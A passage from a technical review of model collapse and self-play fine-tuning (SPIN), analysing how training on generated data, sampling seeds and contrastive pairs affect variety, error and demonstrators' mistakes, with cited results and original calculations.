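Replacing the data raised the tenth model's perplexity from about 6 to 18 at a temperature of 1, and to about 19,000 at a temperature of 0.3. So how a model samples its text can matter far more than the number of rounds. When the data accumulated, the loss fell slightly, probably because later models had more data and so trained for more steps. Models trained on growing sets of purely generated stories still got worse, so a larger dataset alone doesn't prevent the decline.

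To explain the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from $d$ inputs. Each round adds $T$ examples with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected error of the $n$th model is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n\quad\text{(replacing)},\qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\quad\text{(accumulating)}$$

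When new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so after 100 models the error is 100 times the first model's. When data accumulate, the $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error as the first batch's. The total error is then 1.63 times the first model's after 100 models, and never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times it. If each round replaces the data with a larger generated set, the factor is about 5.2 after 100 models and keeps growing slowly.

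A bounded error does not mean the models have converged, because the later models are still worse than the first, which used only real data, and they never recover. Variety can also shrink while the loss stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on faces, the generated faces seemed to lose details such as glasses and accessories, even when data accumulated.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same contrast in other settings. For a bell curve with $n$ new samples per round, they proved that accumulation leaves the expected variance at

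$$\sigma_0^2\;\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the original variance. This is 84% of the original for ten samples and 98% for a hundred. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a set of instructions and answers. The loss on real answers rose when generated data replaced the old data but not when the data accumulated. In a compromise that limits computing costs, they kept all the data but trained each model on a random subset of fixed size. The loss then usually levelled off, at a higher value than with full accumulation.

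Models can still collapse when generated data are added to the real data instead of replacing them. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, maximum likelihood avoids collapse even if the share of real data shrinks toward zero. But it also constructs artificial cases where maximum likelihood works well on real data and collapses arbitrarily fast once generated data are added.

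### How much real data is enough

SPIN resembles a setting in which developers keep one fixed set of real data and add new generated data each round. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied this setting with the generated data as positive examples. Let κ be the number of generated examples per real one. With unlimited samples and a starting model close to the best one, they proved that the process returns to the best model if

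$$\kappa\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac12$$

Here ε is the distance between the best model and the real data, α measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at the best model, and $L$ limits how much that sharpness varies between examples. If the model can match the data exactly, ε is zero and the condition requires more than two real examples for every generated one.

Bertrand and colleagues emphasise that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a short original calculation shows that it is stricter than necessary. If the model can match any distribution and has unlimited samples, each new model is a weighted average of the data and the old model, so each round leaves a fraction $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ of the gap between them. With equal numbers of real and generated examples, the gap halves each round. With 10% real data it still shrinks by a tenth, which may be why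 keeping 10% of wikitext2 helped so much. The gap stops shrinking only when training uses no real data.

In Bertrand and colleagues' experiments with image generators, training only on generated images made every model worse. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 was stable even with equal numbers of real and generated images, but one trained on faces was stable only with fewer than one generated image for every two real ones. Both models' precision fell over the rounds while their recall rose, so by this measure they lost realism rather than coverage. A different type of generator showed the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10.

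The amount of real data matters as well as its share. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on many combinations of real and generated answers. The number of real answers alone explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and their share of the data alone explained 34%. Adding about as many generated answers as real ones reduced the loss when there were at most 1,024 real answers, but with more real answers, adding generated ones almost always increased it. SPIN's 50,000 demonstrations far exceed that number, although Kazdan and colleagues trained on generated answers only as positive examples.

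### Disagreements about what counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some require the loss on real data to rise, whether by any amount, catastrophically or without limit. Others require the distribution of the model's output to lose variance, rare content or whole categories, or to gain content that never occurs in real data. Another concerns how quickly performance improves with more data.

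These differences lead researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same results. In one experiment on generated faces, FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the images had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with a bounded error, since performance can stop improving without getting worse.

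Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that unlimited decline is unlikely for models trained on web data, because developers keep old data and filter new data. They consider the loss of rare content a real concern, though they don't know how much will disappear or how fast.

They also estimate that a model that repeatedly refits itself to $M$ of its own samples collapses totally in a time proportional to $M$ times the entropy of the original distribution. This estimate works for two possible outcomes but is too long when there are many. Every example in a new sample is a copy of one in the old sample, so after about $2M$ rounds, on average, all of them descend from a single original example, however many outcomes there were at the start. With 50,000 samples, that is still about 100,000 rounds, so their practical point stands. A SPIN run of four or five rounds could lose rare answers through this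 process but could not come close to total collapse.

### When the model's own text is the negative example

A model that trains only on its own answers can't recover from total collapse, because if it always answers A, its training data contain only A. In self-contrastive fine-tuning, the next round would still include the human-written answers B and C as positive examples, and every negative example would be A. Training would then raise the probability of B and C and lower that of A. Total collapse is therefore not a fixed point in this setting, and the proof that training must end in it does not apply.

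The human answers prevent collapse by adding fresh information. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* similarly finds that ordinary retraining does not lead to collapse if a person or a better model checks the generated data.

The table compares how errors build up under each method. It assumes the model can match the human distribution, every round reaches the minimum of its loss, and there is enough data for large-sample approximations to hold. The first two rows follow from Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formulas, and the third is an original calculation like the earlier one for SPIN.

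| Training data in each round | Fraction of the old error that remains | Variance of the error, relative to SFT on the human data |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model's answers only | 1 | Grows by 1 each round |
| All human and generated answers so far | 1, but new noise shrinks each round | At most 1.64 |
| Human answers plus κ generated ones each, as positive examples | $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ | $(1+3\kappa)/(1+2\kappa)$, at most 1.5 |
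| Human answers against an equal number of the model's own (SPIN) | $1-1/\lambda$ | $2\lambda/(2\lambda-1)$ if λ is above 1/2 |

With λ = 1, SPIN removes all of the old error but ends with a variance of 2, slightly worse than the 1.5 or 1.64 from adding generated answers to the human ones. With λ = 5, the variance is only 1.1. In this approximation, no method does better than plain SFT, because the model's own samples contain no new information about the demonstrators.

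When λ is below 1/2, exact SPIN rounds can still overshoot and destroy variety, but the favoured answer then changes from round to round. In model collapse, the model settles permanently on one answer.

### Where self-contrastive training can still lose variety

Limited human data can still leave out rare answers. If demonstrators give some answer once in 50,000 times, a set of 50,000 demonstrations has a 37% chance of missing it. Under repeated self-training, the chance of losing it would rise to 84% after ten rounds. In SPIN, any answer in the demonstrations is used as a positive example in every round.

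An answer missing from the demonstrations is more easily lost. The starting model may have learned it from other text and give it at the right rate. It will then appear about once among each round's negative examples and never among the positive ones, so training on it directly can only lower its probability. If it becomes too rare to be sampled, this direct effect stops, but there are no positive examples of it to raise its probability again. Similar answers in the demonstrations might still restore it, since the network treats related text alike, or might make it even less likely through the likelihood displacement described earlier.

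Having only one human answer per prompt can also reduce variety, because a model can memorise that answer. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, and people would answer each one with A 70% of the time and B 30%. The demonstrations will contain about 700 A's and 300 B's. A model that generalises learns to give both answers to every prompt in that ratio, while a model that memorises gives only A to 700 prompts and only B to the other 300. Both models answer A about 70% of the time overall, but if someone asks the same question twice, the first model gives different answers 42% of the time and the second never does.

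SPIN encourages this kind of memorisation because it uses the same human answer to a prompt in every round. Exact training would therefore converge to a model that gives only that answer to the prompt. The levelling-off of the loss and the small number of updates limit memorisation, but more rounds allow more of it. New human answers to the same prompts would avoid the problem, unlike new samples from the model.

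Low-temperature sampling has opposite effects in the two kinds of training. If a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and trains on its own answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, the probability of the most common answer would rise to 57% after one round and 95% after five, even with unlimited samples. This increase explains much of the damage at a temperature of 0.3 in the TinyStories experiment.

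In self-contrastive training, the likely answers are over-represented among the negative examples, so training lowers their probability. The following calculation is original. At temperature $\tau$, an exact SPIN round comes to rest when the sampled answers match the human ones, which happens at

$$p^*\;\propto\;p_{\text{data}}^{\,\tau}$$

When the training temperature τ is below 1, this distribution is flatter than the human one, so the model's answers would look right at τ but too varied at a temperature of 1. Each exact round multiplies the remaining log gap by $1-1/(\lambda\tau)$, so convergence requires λ to exceed $1/(2\tau)$ instead of 1/2. Lowering the temperature therefore makes overshoot more likely.

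Truncation, by contrast, keeps unlikely text out of the negative examples, so training does not correct it. That text adds variety to the model's full distribution, but much of it may be nonsense.

### Measuring variety in text

In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements of repeated training on text. They trained language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on the models' own continuations of Wikipedia passages. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 continuations. Their main measure was the share of distinct four-word sequences across 800 continuations.

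They traced the fastest losses of variety to the random numbers used for sampling. A program generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives every prompt in a batch the same random draws when developers set one seed for the batch. These draws favour the same words at the same positions in many unrelated texts, and training makes those words more likely. If the next generation reuses the seed, the same words appear even more often. The table shows the share of distinct four-word sequences for StableLM-2-1.6B.

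| Random draws | At the start | After 3 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all prompts, repeated every generation | 0.981 | 0.152 |
| Shared by all prompts, new every generation | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| Separate for each prompt, repeated every generation | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Separate for each prompt, new every generation | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Seven models from five families showed the same contrast, with scores falling to between 0.045 and 0.38 under shared and repeated draws but staying at 0.98 or above under separate draws. The damage also remained in the affected StableLM model itself. When Liu and Han sampled from it with separate draws, 46% of its texts still contained the phrase that had filled every text before.

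This casts some doubt on earlier reports of rapid collapse. Liu and Han found the same kind of shared seed in Kazdan and colleagues' code. In one released dataset from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Training on so many copies could make replacement look more harmful than it is, but Liu and Han did not test how much the copies affected the results.

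A shared seed could also distort self-contrastive training. The same phrases would appear in many negative examples, and training would make them less likely even if the model didn't overuse them. With λ above 1/2, repeating the draws should shift the resting point by a fixed amount instead of causing runaway growth, because the human answers in the next round counteract the error. No published experiment has tested this.

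Incoherent text can still score high on a count of distinct phrases. Even with separate draws, Granite-3.3-2B produced meaningless strings of words by the second generation and loops of brackets and punctuation by the third, yet the share of distinct four-word sequences in its output stayed near 1 throughout. Two Qwen models also became incoherent while their scores remained high. The other five models drifted slowly, and the perplexity of their text under GPT-2-large, an older language model used as a judge, rose to about 1.3 to 2 times its starting value. A measure of variety therefore needs to be paired with a measure of quality, as it did for the text GANs.

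Loss of variety in preference training has separate causes, so it shouldn't count as evidence about SPIN. Wu and colleagues, for example, measured a loss of variety in training that selected or paired answers by correctness. Such training can keep favouring the same answer even after the model gives it often. If each round doubles the odds of an answer that starts at 50%, its probability reaches 97% after five rounds. But in SPIN, an answer that becomes more common in the model's output than in human text should lose probability in the next round.

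None of the SPIN experiments described in earlier sections measured how varied a model's answers to the same prompt were from round to round. Yang and colleagues measured how similar each answer was to one demonstrator's answer, not how much the model's answers varied. Neon's negative extrapolation increased recall in the image experiments, which is some indirect evidence about variety, but Neon uses no human data as positive examples.

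A direct test would be fairly easy to run because Chen and colleagues released their models from all four rounds. Researchers could sample 50 answers to each of several hundred new prompts, at a temperature of 1 and with a separate seed for each answer. They would need as many answers from the demonstrators for comparison. Counts of distinct phrases would show changes in wording, and distances between numerical representations of the answers would show changes in meaning. Researchers could estimate the model's entropy without an extra tool by averaging $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the model's own answers, since the model can compute this value exactly for each answer.

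## What happens to the demonstrators' mistakes

The demonstrators' answers contain both mistakes and rare, useful content, and self-contrastive fine-tuning treats the two the same way. A model that converges makes the demonstrators' mistakes as often as they do, and a model that overshoots can make some of them far more often. Contrastive training can also make a model's answers better than those it was trained on, but the best evidence comes from pairs that differ from SPIN's in an important way.

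### Copying, amplifying and filtering

Suppose demonstrators make some mistake in 20% of their answers to a certain kind of question. A trained model copies the mistake if the same mistake appears in about 20% of its answers to new questions of that kind. It amplifies the mistake if its rate is higher, and filters it if its rate is lower.

How often the model makes a mistake after training should be compared with how often the demonstrators make it, not with the model's own rate before training. If the demonstrators make a mistake 20% of the time, a model that goes from 10% to 20% has only copied them, even though it now makes the mistake twice as often. A model that goes from 10% to 15% may only have stalled halfway. Training could be said to filter out the mistake only if the model still made it less often than the demonstrators while fully picking up their harmless habits.

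If training converges exactly, the model copies every mistake, because it gives each answer, right or wrong, as often as the demonstrators do. Overshoot depends on the density ratio, which is unrelated to correctness. In the earlier example, the demonstrators gave answer C 20% of the time and the model started at 10%. If C is a mistake, an exact round with λ = 1 copies it, while λ = 0.1 makes the model give it almost every time. If A is the mistake instead, the same overshoot nearly eliminates it, which could be mistaken for effective filtering, but the next round brings it back.

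In practice, training rounds stop well before the exact solution, but they still move the model in the same direction, toward whatever the demonstrators do more often than it does. Training is therefore most likely to amplify habits peculiar to the demonstrators, whether good or bad.

### Refusals among the reference answers

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the demonstrators' and the model's answers from 0 to 100 for relevance, clarity, accuracy and completeness. In every round of SPIN, about 30% of the model's answers scored at least as high as the demonstrators'. They conclude that SPIN's labels are wrong in about 30% of pairs, and that this noise can make performance fluctuate or decline.

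However, if the model matched its demonstrators perfectly, either answer would be equally likely to get the higher score, so the figure would be at least 50%. A figure of 30% means that the judge still scored most of the demonstrators' answers higher. Also, SPIN's labels record only who wrote each answer, so they are wrong only if the goal is quality rather than resemblance to the demonstrators.

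Some of the reference answers are bad. One prompt asks for a paraphrase of a sarcastic sentence about fathers who never let their children win at kickball. The reference answer just asks for a rephrasing, while the model's answer explains what the sentence means.

Other cases are less clear. One prompt asks for a review of a recent clothing purchase, and the reference answer is "I am incapable of purchasing clothes or reviewing them." The model instead wrote a review praising a soft blue blouse for complementing its skin tone. Another prompt asks about childhood visits to a science museum. In the reference answer, the assistant says it can't go to places, while the model's answer described remembering a life-sized replica of the solar system.

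Yang and colleagues say the clothing refusal misinterprets what the user wanted, which is fair if the user wanted a sample review. But a language model wrote the "human" answer, so the refusal is also true, and the blouse in that answer is invented.

The SPIN model seems to have learned this habit. When a prompt advertised a red wine in a stylish wooden box and asked for a description of the box, it answered that it didn't have the details. When asked about a masterpiece of its own, it said it couldn't create one and offered general remarks about creativity. Two examples are too few to show whether it refused more or less often than its demonstrators.

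### Replacing the demonstrators with a judge

From the second round on, Yang and colleagues' method, DNPO, uses the higher-scoring answer as the positive example, or the demonstrator's if the scores are tied. This changes what training aims at, as a short original calculation shows. Suppose the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability $q$ whenever the two meet, whoever wrote them. The best margin then depends only on $q$, and an exact round without added noise multiplies the odds of A against B by

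$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The demonstrators' probabilities now affect only how often A and B are compared, not which one gains or by how much. If the judge prefers A two times out of three and λ is 1, the odds of A double every round, even if the demonstrators nearly always answer B. The model stops changing only when it always gives the judge's preferred answer. The human distribution remains the target only among answers that the judge always scores equally.

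Relabelling can therefore filter out any mistake that the judge detects, but it also trains the judge's errors into the model. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received only the question and one answer at a time, so it could not check a plausible invention against a source. On the wine question, the DNPO model described a box of about 14 by 9 by 4 inches with a hinged lid and a felt lining. The prompt mentions none of this, yet Yang and colleagues present the answer as better than SPIN's refusal. If the judge often scores confident detail above an honest refusal, relabelling will teach the model to invent details.

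We can't tell from the benchmark scores whether this happened. Relabelling alone changed SPIN's TruthfulQA score by +1.5, −0.7 and −0.5 points in three successive rounds. The full method, which also adds noise, finished 3.4 points ahead of SPIN. But these tests used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which would not reveal invented details in free text.

In the last round, GPT-4o-mini preferred DNPO's answers to SPIN's in 57.5% of comparisons and SPIN's in 28.1%. This is weak evidence that DNPO's answers were better, because GPT-4o-mini had also chosen DNPO's positive examples. Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku as judges, which guards against biases specific to one model but not against biases that language models share.

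### Does SPIN filter falsehoods?

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SPIN gained 11 points on TruthfulQA, while another epoch of SFT gained less than a point. This is the best evidence that SPIN itself filters out demonstrators' mistakes. It might suggest that contrasting human text with the model's own removes the common falsehoods that the test's questions tend to elicit.

But the OpenAI models that wrote the demonstrations may have produced fewer of these falsehoods than the 7-billion-parameter model did. If so, copying them would also raise the score. To tell copying from filtering, we would need the demonstrators' score, which Chen and colleagues don't report. The gain was also much smaller in later reruns. Yang and colleagues' Zephyr-7B rose from 34.0 to 38.3 and their Llama model from 32.6 to 33.3, although they scored the test differently.

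In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, SPIN corrected a mistake that the demonstrator had not made. The question was whether two addresses in Bonn were the same place. The correct reference answer was no, but the starting model answered yes. After the first round, the model still answered yes and added that the institute there had moved and changed its name. After the second, it answered no.

The answers about Horsham's economy changed in the opposite direction. After the disclaimer copied from the demonstrator, the first round's answer named a drug company with a presence in the town, the second cited reports from the national statistics office, and the third gave the growth rates mentioned earlier.

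Li and colleagues, who derived a generalisation of SPIN from reward learning, state in their abstract that their algorithms are robust to low-quality demonstrations. None of their experiments tests this by adding such demonstrations. In their experiment with a separate reward model, an outside model first picked the best 10,000 demonstrations from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of ranked pairs, which removed bad demonstrations.

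They also tested the trained models on unseen pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Although every method had trained only on preferred answers, SFT gave the rejected ones higher log-probabilities on average, while both reward-learning methods favoured the preferred ones. This suggests that the reward-learning methods learned something about quality from good demonstrations, but it doesn't show what they would learn from bad ones. The cap on the reward in their theory doesn't guard against mistakes either, because it limits correct answers just as much.

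Another measurement by Li and colleagues is evidence against filtering in SPIN. To filter out mistakes, training has to raise the probability of good answers more than that of bad ones. Li and colleagues checked how often the preferred answer in UltraFeedback, a set of ranked answers, had gained more log-probability than the rejected one. This happened 42.6% of the time for SFT, 42.8% for SPIN and 55.6% for their version with more frequent sampling. SPIN therefore favored the preferred answers about as often as SFT did, and both did so less often than the 50% expected by chance. Answer length may have distorted these figures, because changes in log-probability add up over tokens.

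### Learning from two weak sources

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by training on bad answers if they are contrasted with worse ones. They used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, to prefer a small model's answers to those of an even smaller one.

| Preferred source | Its own average | Rejected source | Its own average | Tülu after training |
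|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5 | Llama 3.2 1B | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 63.4 |

Tülu's original preference data, which relied on much stronger models and GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0. In a separate experiment with pairs of weak answers, SFT on the preferred answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. A plausible explanation is that mistakes common to both sources largely cancel, while training makes the mistakes that are more frequent in the weaker source less likely.

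In SPIN, however, the rejected answers come from the model itself. Geng and colleagues tested nearly this setup as a control, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family to its own. The control always chose the most likely token when generating answers, but it was otherwise one round of SPIN with a demonstrator weaker than the model. The average score fell from 63.9 to 63.2. When they reversed the pairs, so that the model's own answers became the positive examples, it rose to 64.3 instead. Both differences are small, but they suggest that SPIN makes a model worse when its demonstrators are worse than it is.

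Their results also cast doubt on the idea that wrongly ordered pairs cause SPIN's declines. Labelling pairs by model size agreed with GPT-4o's ratings only 80.5% of the time, yet relabelling them with GPT-4o gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 without relabelling. The TruthfulQA score did rise from 57.7 to 62.4, so an outside judge may help with some kinds of mistake.

In the same paper, Geng and colleagues report a case of amplification. They gave each answer a fixed number of sections with bold headings and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on these answers. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per answer.

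| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

Training on pairs that differed by one heading led the model to turn nearly every word into a heading. The pairs never included an answer with too many headings, so nothing in them could stop the number from growing. SPIN would use such answers as negative examples in the next round, which would push the number back down. But SPIN has the same weakness within a round, because its negative examples stay fixed while the model changes.

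Contrasting better answers with worse ones doesn't always help a model. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Both the preferred and the rejected answers became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

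### How far to follow an imperfect demonstrator

To explain why weak pairs can help, Geng and colleagues analyse a simple classifier, the student, that sorts random points into two classes. The student is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Training it to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves it, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions. This helps if the benefit from the teachers' accuracy gap outweighs any harm from their errors, which can line up with the student's and amplify them.

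In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely point in similar directions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student that is 80% accurate.

SPIN corresponds to making a frozen copy of the student the rejected teacher. The following calculation is original and uses their update rule. If $\theta_0$ is the student's starting direction and $\theta_c$ the demonstrator's, both of length one, training moves the student along

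$$\theta=(1-a)\,\theta_0+a\,\theta_c$$

with $a$ growing from zero. The table shows the accuracy of a student that starts at 80% with a demonstrator that is only 70% accurate.

| Distance moved, $a$ | Errors unrelated | Errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 0.5 | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 60.9% |

At $a=1$, the student copies the demonstrator exactly. If the student's original errors are unrelated to the demonstrator's, stopping a quarter of the way to that point makes the student better than both the demonstrator and its original self, because the errors partly average out. If the two share their errors, every step makes the student worse. At $a=2$, the student is worse than the demonstrator in both cases.

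The student's own labels add nothing to the gain at $a=0.25$. Subtracting $\theta_0$ only shortens the student's vector, and a plain step toward the demonstrator would reach the same angle. Only contrast can take the student past $a=1$, and beyond that point the demonstrator's errors grow.

A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, but shared errors probably play the same role in both. SPIN usually starts after SFT on the same demonstrators' answers, so the model has already learned some of their mistakes. Its errors are therefore less likely to be unrelated to theirs.

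### Planting mistakes to test for filtering

Chen, Yang, Li and their respective colleagues all used demonstrations whose mistakes nobody had counted, so their results can't distinguish between the three outcomes. Geng and colleagues' test with headings was more controlled, but its pairs stayed fixed and the habit it examined was harmless.

Researchers could test SPIN by inserting a false claim into 10% of the demonstrators' answers on some topic and a harmless phrase into a different 10%. They would first check that the model rarely produced either. After each round, they would count how often each appeared in the model's answers to new questions on that topic.

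If the harmless phrase and the mistaken claim both settled near 10%, the model would be copying the demonstrators. If both went well above 10%, it would be amplifying whatever distinguished them. If the phrase reached 10% and the claim stayed at 2%, training would be filtering out the mistake, perhaps because it conflicted with what the model had learned earlier. Without the phrase for comparison, a low rate for the claim could mean that the model had not learned much. An SFT run on the same answers would show whether contrast contributed to the result.

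The researchers should also plant a mistake that the starting model makes more often than the demonstrators do. If the model's rate of this mistake falls below the demonstrators' rate in one round and rises above it in the next, that would suggest overshoot. Researchers who measured the rate only once could mistake overshoot for filtering.

### The ceiling on a fixed target

Chen and colleagues concede that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model's performance, and they suggest letting the target change during training to get past it. The ceiling follows from their theory, since a model that has matched its demonstrators has nothing more to learn from them.

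A model that matches its demonstrators can still be more accurate than they are, depending on how its outputs are sampled. If the demonstrators give the right answer 50% of the time and two different wrong answers 30% and 20% of the time, a model that matches them is also right 50% of the time. Sampling from it at a temperature of one half raises that to 66%, because the right answer is the most common one. If the most common answer is a shared misconception, lowering the temperature makes the model wrong more often. It is therefore easiest for the model to exceed the demonstrators' accuracy where their mistakes are spread across different answers.

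Geng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences between human-level answers might train models that surpass people. Their experiments support part of this, because Tülu surpassed both of the models it learned from. But this approach needs a person, or a rule such as preferring the larger model's answer, to pick the better of two answers. SPIN prefers an answer only because a demonstrator wrote it, and once the model matches the demonstrators, authorship no longer indicates which answer is better.

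Like Geng and colleagues' method, relabelling with a judge lets a model surpass the demonstrators by no longer using their distribution as the target. The model is then limited by what the judge can recognise.

The ceiling probably doesn't explain the plateaus in published SPIN runs. Yang and colleagues' model levelled off while it was still far from its demonstrators, and GPT-4o-mini preferred most of the demonstrators' answers to the model's. Such a model can still copy good habits from the demonstrators, as well as mistakes.
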